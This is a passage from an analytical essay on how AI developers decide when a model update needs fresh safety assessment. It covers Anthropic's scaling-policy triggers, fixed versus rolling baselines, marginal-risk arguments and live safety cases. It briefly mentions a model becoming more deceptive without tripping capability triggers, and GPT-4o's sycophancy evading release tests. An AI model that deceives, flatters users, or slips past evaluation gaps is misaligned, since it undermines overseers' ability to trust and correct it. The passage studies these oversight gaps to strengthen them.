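Companies also have policies of their own that decide when a new model needs a full assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May that year, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Either of these was enough:

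1. It did better on automated tests in risky fields by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute. Effective compute counts more efficient training methods as if they were extra computing power.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

If neither applied, "no further testing is necessary", unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

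This baseline stays fixed between comprehensive assessments, which affects when a model reaches the fourfold limit. If each version had three times the effective compute of the one before, comparing each with its predecessor would never have reached the limit. Because Anthropic compared each version with the last fully assessed model, the second version would have reached it, with nine times that model's effective compute. Each comprehensive assessment reset the baseline, but Anthropic judged the assessed model against absolute thresholds, such as whether it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, so models couldn't gradually pass those thresholds through a series of favourable comparisons.

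The six-month limit covered improvements that Anthropic couldn't measure. The company acknowledged that it used calendar time because it had no better metric. Calendar time is crude, since a month of careful tuning may change a model more than five months of minor fixes, but it is easy to check whether six months have passed.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company with the AI assistant could probably have released version 3.1 without a full assessment. A few weeks of post-training would hardly amount to a fourfold increase in effective compute, and only five months have passed since version 3. The terminal would have counted as just another improvement within the six months. The EU's drafters treat a new tool as a possible reason in itself for an update, which suits version 3.1 much better. Version 3.2, due five months later, would have needed the full assessment under Anthropic's policy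 because ten months would have passed since version 3.

The trigger was also meant to detect growing capability, so an update that made a model more deceptive but no more skilled would not have set it off until the six months were up. Cyberattacks had no threshold in 2025, but Anthropic listed them as a capability to keep under review, with tests before or after release.

Anthropic had another shortcut for judging whether a model could automate AI research. It would rule this out if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The shortcut was sound, because a model that fails at such tasks is very unlikely to replace a full-time researcher. But once a model passes this easier test, the developer has to test for the dangerous ability directly. Leading models have probably passed it by now, since they solve nearly all of AISI's longest hacking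 tasks, which take experts eight hours or more.

### Risk reports and marginal risk

Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on published Risk Reports, which describe the dangers, the safeguards and the overall level of risk from the company's models at the time of publication. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that a developer might cover a broad category of models with a single analysis instead of writing a new one for each release. This would resemble a safety case with a buffer for expected improvements. It is reasonable if the developer sets the category's limits in advance, because a developer that decides after each release whether the new model belongs can widen the category to include whatever it has built.

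A third-party summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, reports that the February 2026 version requires Anthropic to publish a discussion when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous Risk Report. If that is right, the baseline stays fixed between reports, as it did between comprehensive assessments. But "significantly" leaves more to judgement than a fourfold increase in effective compute, and a published discussion may involve much less testing than a comprehensive assessment.

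The 2026 policy uses a well-chosen fixed baseline in one place. Anthropic treats a doubled rate of progress as a sign that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. The rate must be twice what the company would expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. If progress sped up by 40% a year, it would be more than twice the rate without AI's help by the third year (1.4³ ≈ 2.7), but comparing each year with the one before would never show a doubling.

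Anthropic has revised the policy often. In April 2026 it clarified its definition of this threshold after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer, and it described the changes as minor. The version in force since July is the fifth of the year. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology moves so fast, but it means that the previous model may have been accepted under different rules. Anyone who cites an earlier acceptance should say which version of the policy applied.

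A larger change concerns the risk that Anthropic promises to control. The earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, so it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company may decide to proceed partly on the basis of marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what already exists. In that case its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

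An argument from marginal risk also compares a new system with an existing one, but the existing system doesn't have to be safe. The EU's Code uses such an argument to exempt a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This is sound because someone who stole the exempt model would gain nothing they couldn't get legally. The argument is weaker when a developer uses it to justify releasing a model as capable as a rival's, since a second dangerous model can reach new users or lack the first one's safeguards.

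Marginal-risk arguments can also let risk build up across companies. Suppose one company releases a model that is 10% riskier than the best rival model and argues that the increase is small. The rival then compares its next model with that one and adds another 10%. After eight such releases, the risk has more than doubled. A fixed baseline inside either company wouldn't prevent this, because each company compares its model with the other's. Requiring board approval slows the increase, but a board that sees one report at a time may find each step acceptable. It would help if every such report also compared the new model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.

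### Safety cases that change with the system

The policies so far decide when to write a new assessment. Some researchers want to keep a single safety case up to date instead. In a 2024 proposal that Lee and colleagues summarise, Cârlan and colleagues describe a partly automated system that links the claims in a safety case to live measurements, called safety performance indicators. For version 3, it could work like this:

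1. The company claims that version 3 can't give a beginner serious help with a cyberattack.
2. It links the claim to an indicator, the share of a set of hacking exercises that the model solves, and sets a limit of 20%.
3. The software reruns the exercises on each new version.
4. Version 3.1 solves 26%. The software marks the claim, and every conclusion that depends on it, as unsupported until somebody reviews them.

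This removes much of the temptation to reuse old results, at least for automated tests, because new results arrive without anyone deciding to collect them. It also forces the company to write down how its claims depend on its evidence, which safety cases often leave out.

The software behind a live safety case can monitor only what someone has thought to measure. If OpenAI had used it for GPT-4o in April 2025, it would have marked nothing as unsupported, because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The software also cannot rerun the most informative evaluations, such as months of testing by outside experts or trials in which beginners attempt a dangerous task with the model's help. Developers would still reuse earlier results from these evaluations, and a screen full of fresh indicators might make it easy to forget how old those results are. Showing the date and model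 version beside each piece of evidence would be an easy precaution.

Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that:

- it followed a formal procedure for changes, with a way to return to the old version;
- the new version shows no statistically significant decline from the previous one, or from some alternative system, on safety benchmarks;
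- its indicators stay within limits declared in advance;
- somebody approved the revised safety case and recorded the approval.

The previous version serves as a rolling baseline, and the condition for passing the comparison is weak. Suppose version 3 refuses 97% of harmful requests and version 3.1 refuses 95%. Version 3.1 then obeys two-thirds more harmful requests than version 3, but with 300 prompts for each version, a standard test would detect the decline only about a quarter of the time. A non-inferiority test, which Lee and colleagues use elsewhere, would be stricter.

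The limits on the indicators are more useful because they stay the same from one version to the next. This works only if the company can't quietly loosen them, so changing them should require the same approval as releasing a new version.

When no one has established that the old system was safe, Lee and colleagues suggest combining several measures, such as consistency, skill and behaviour in adversarial games, into one index of marginal risk. A single number makes the decision easier, but it lets an improvement in consistency make up for a decline in resistance to attack. The EU Code is better on this point because it requires every score to pass.

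Lee and colleagues also give the example of inferring that a new language model is safe because it matches or beats the safety benchmark scores of two predecessors that people have used safely for over a year. Two good predecessors are better evidence than one, but they aren't independent cases if the same company trained them with similar methods. GPT-6.1 Astra came from a series that had just improved on most measures of behaviour, but OpenAI decided not to release it.

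Sometimes a new version replaces an accepted one without anyone arguing that the two are similar. Many organisations build products on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The government office that used an AI reviewer for suppliers' bids relied on OpenAI's GPT-4o. If OpenAI changed the model, the office would go on relying on its test of 200 synthetic bids without knowing that it had tested an older version. The office could ask the supplier for a fixed version and regularly rerun a sample of the bids to check that the answers still match.

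Lee and colleagues also propose that government agencies share a registry of verified safety cases, so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes between versions. Each entry would need to include the baseline it relied on, if any, and record whether outsiders had tested that baseline. Reviewers could then follow the entries back and count the comparisons since the last full assessment, a count that Robles found nearly impossible to make for most orthopaedic devices.
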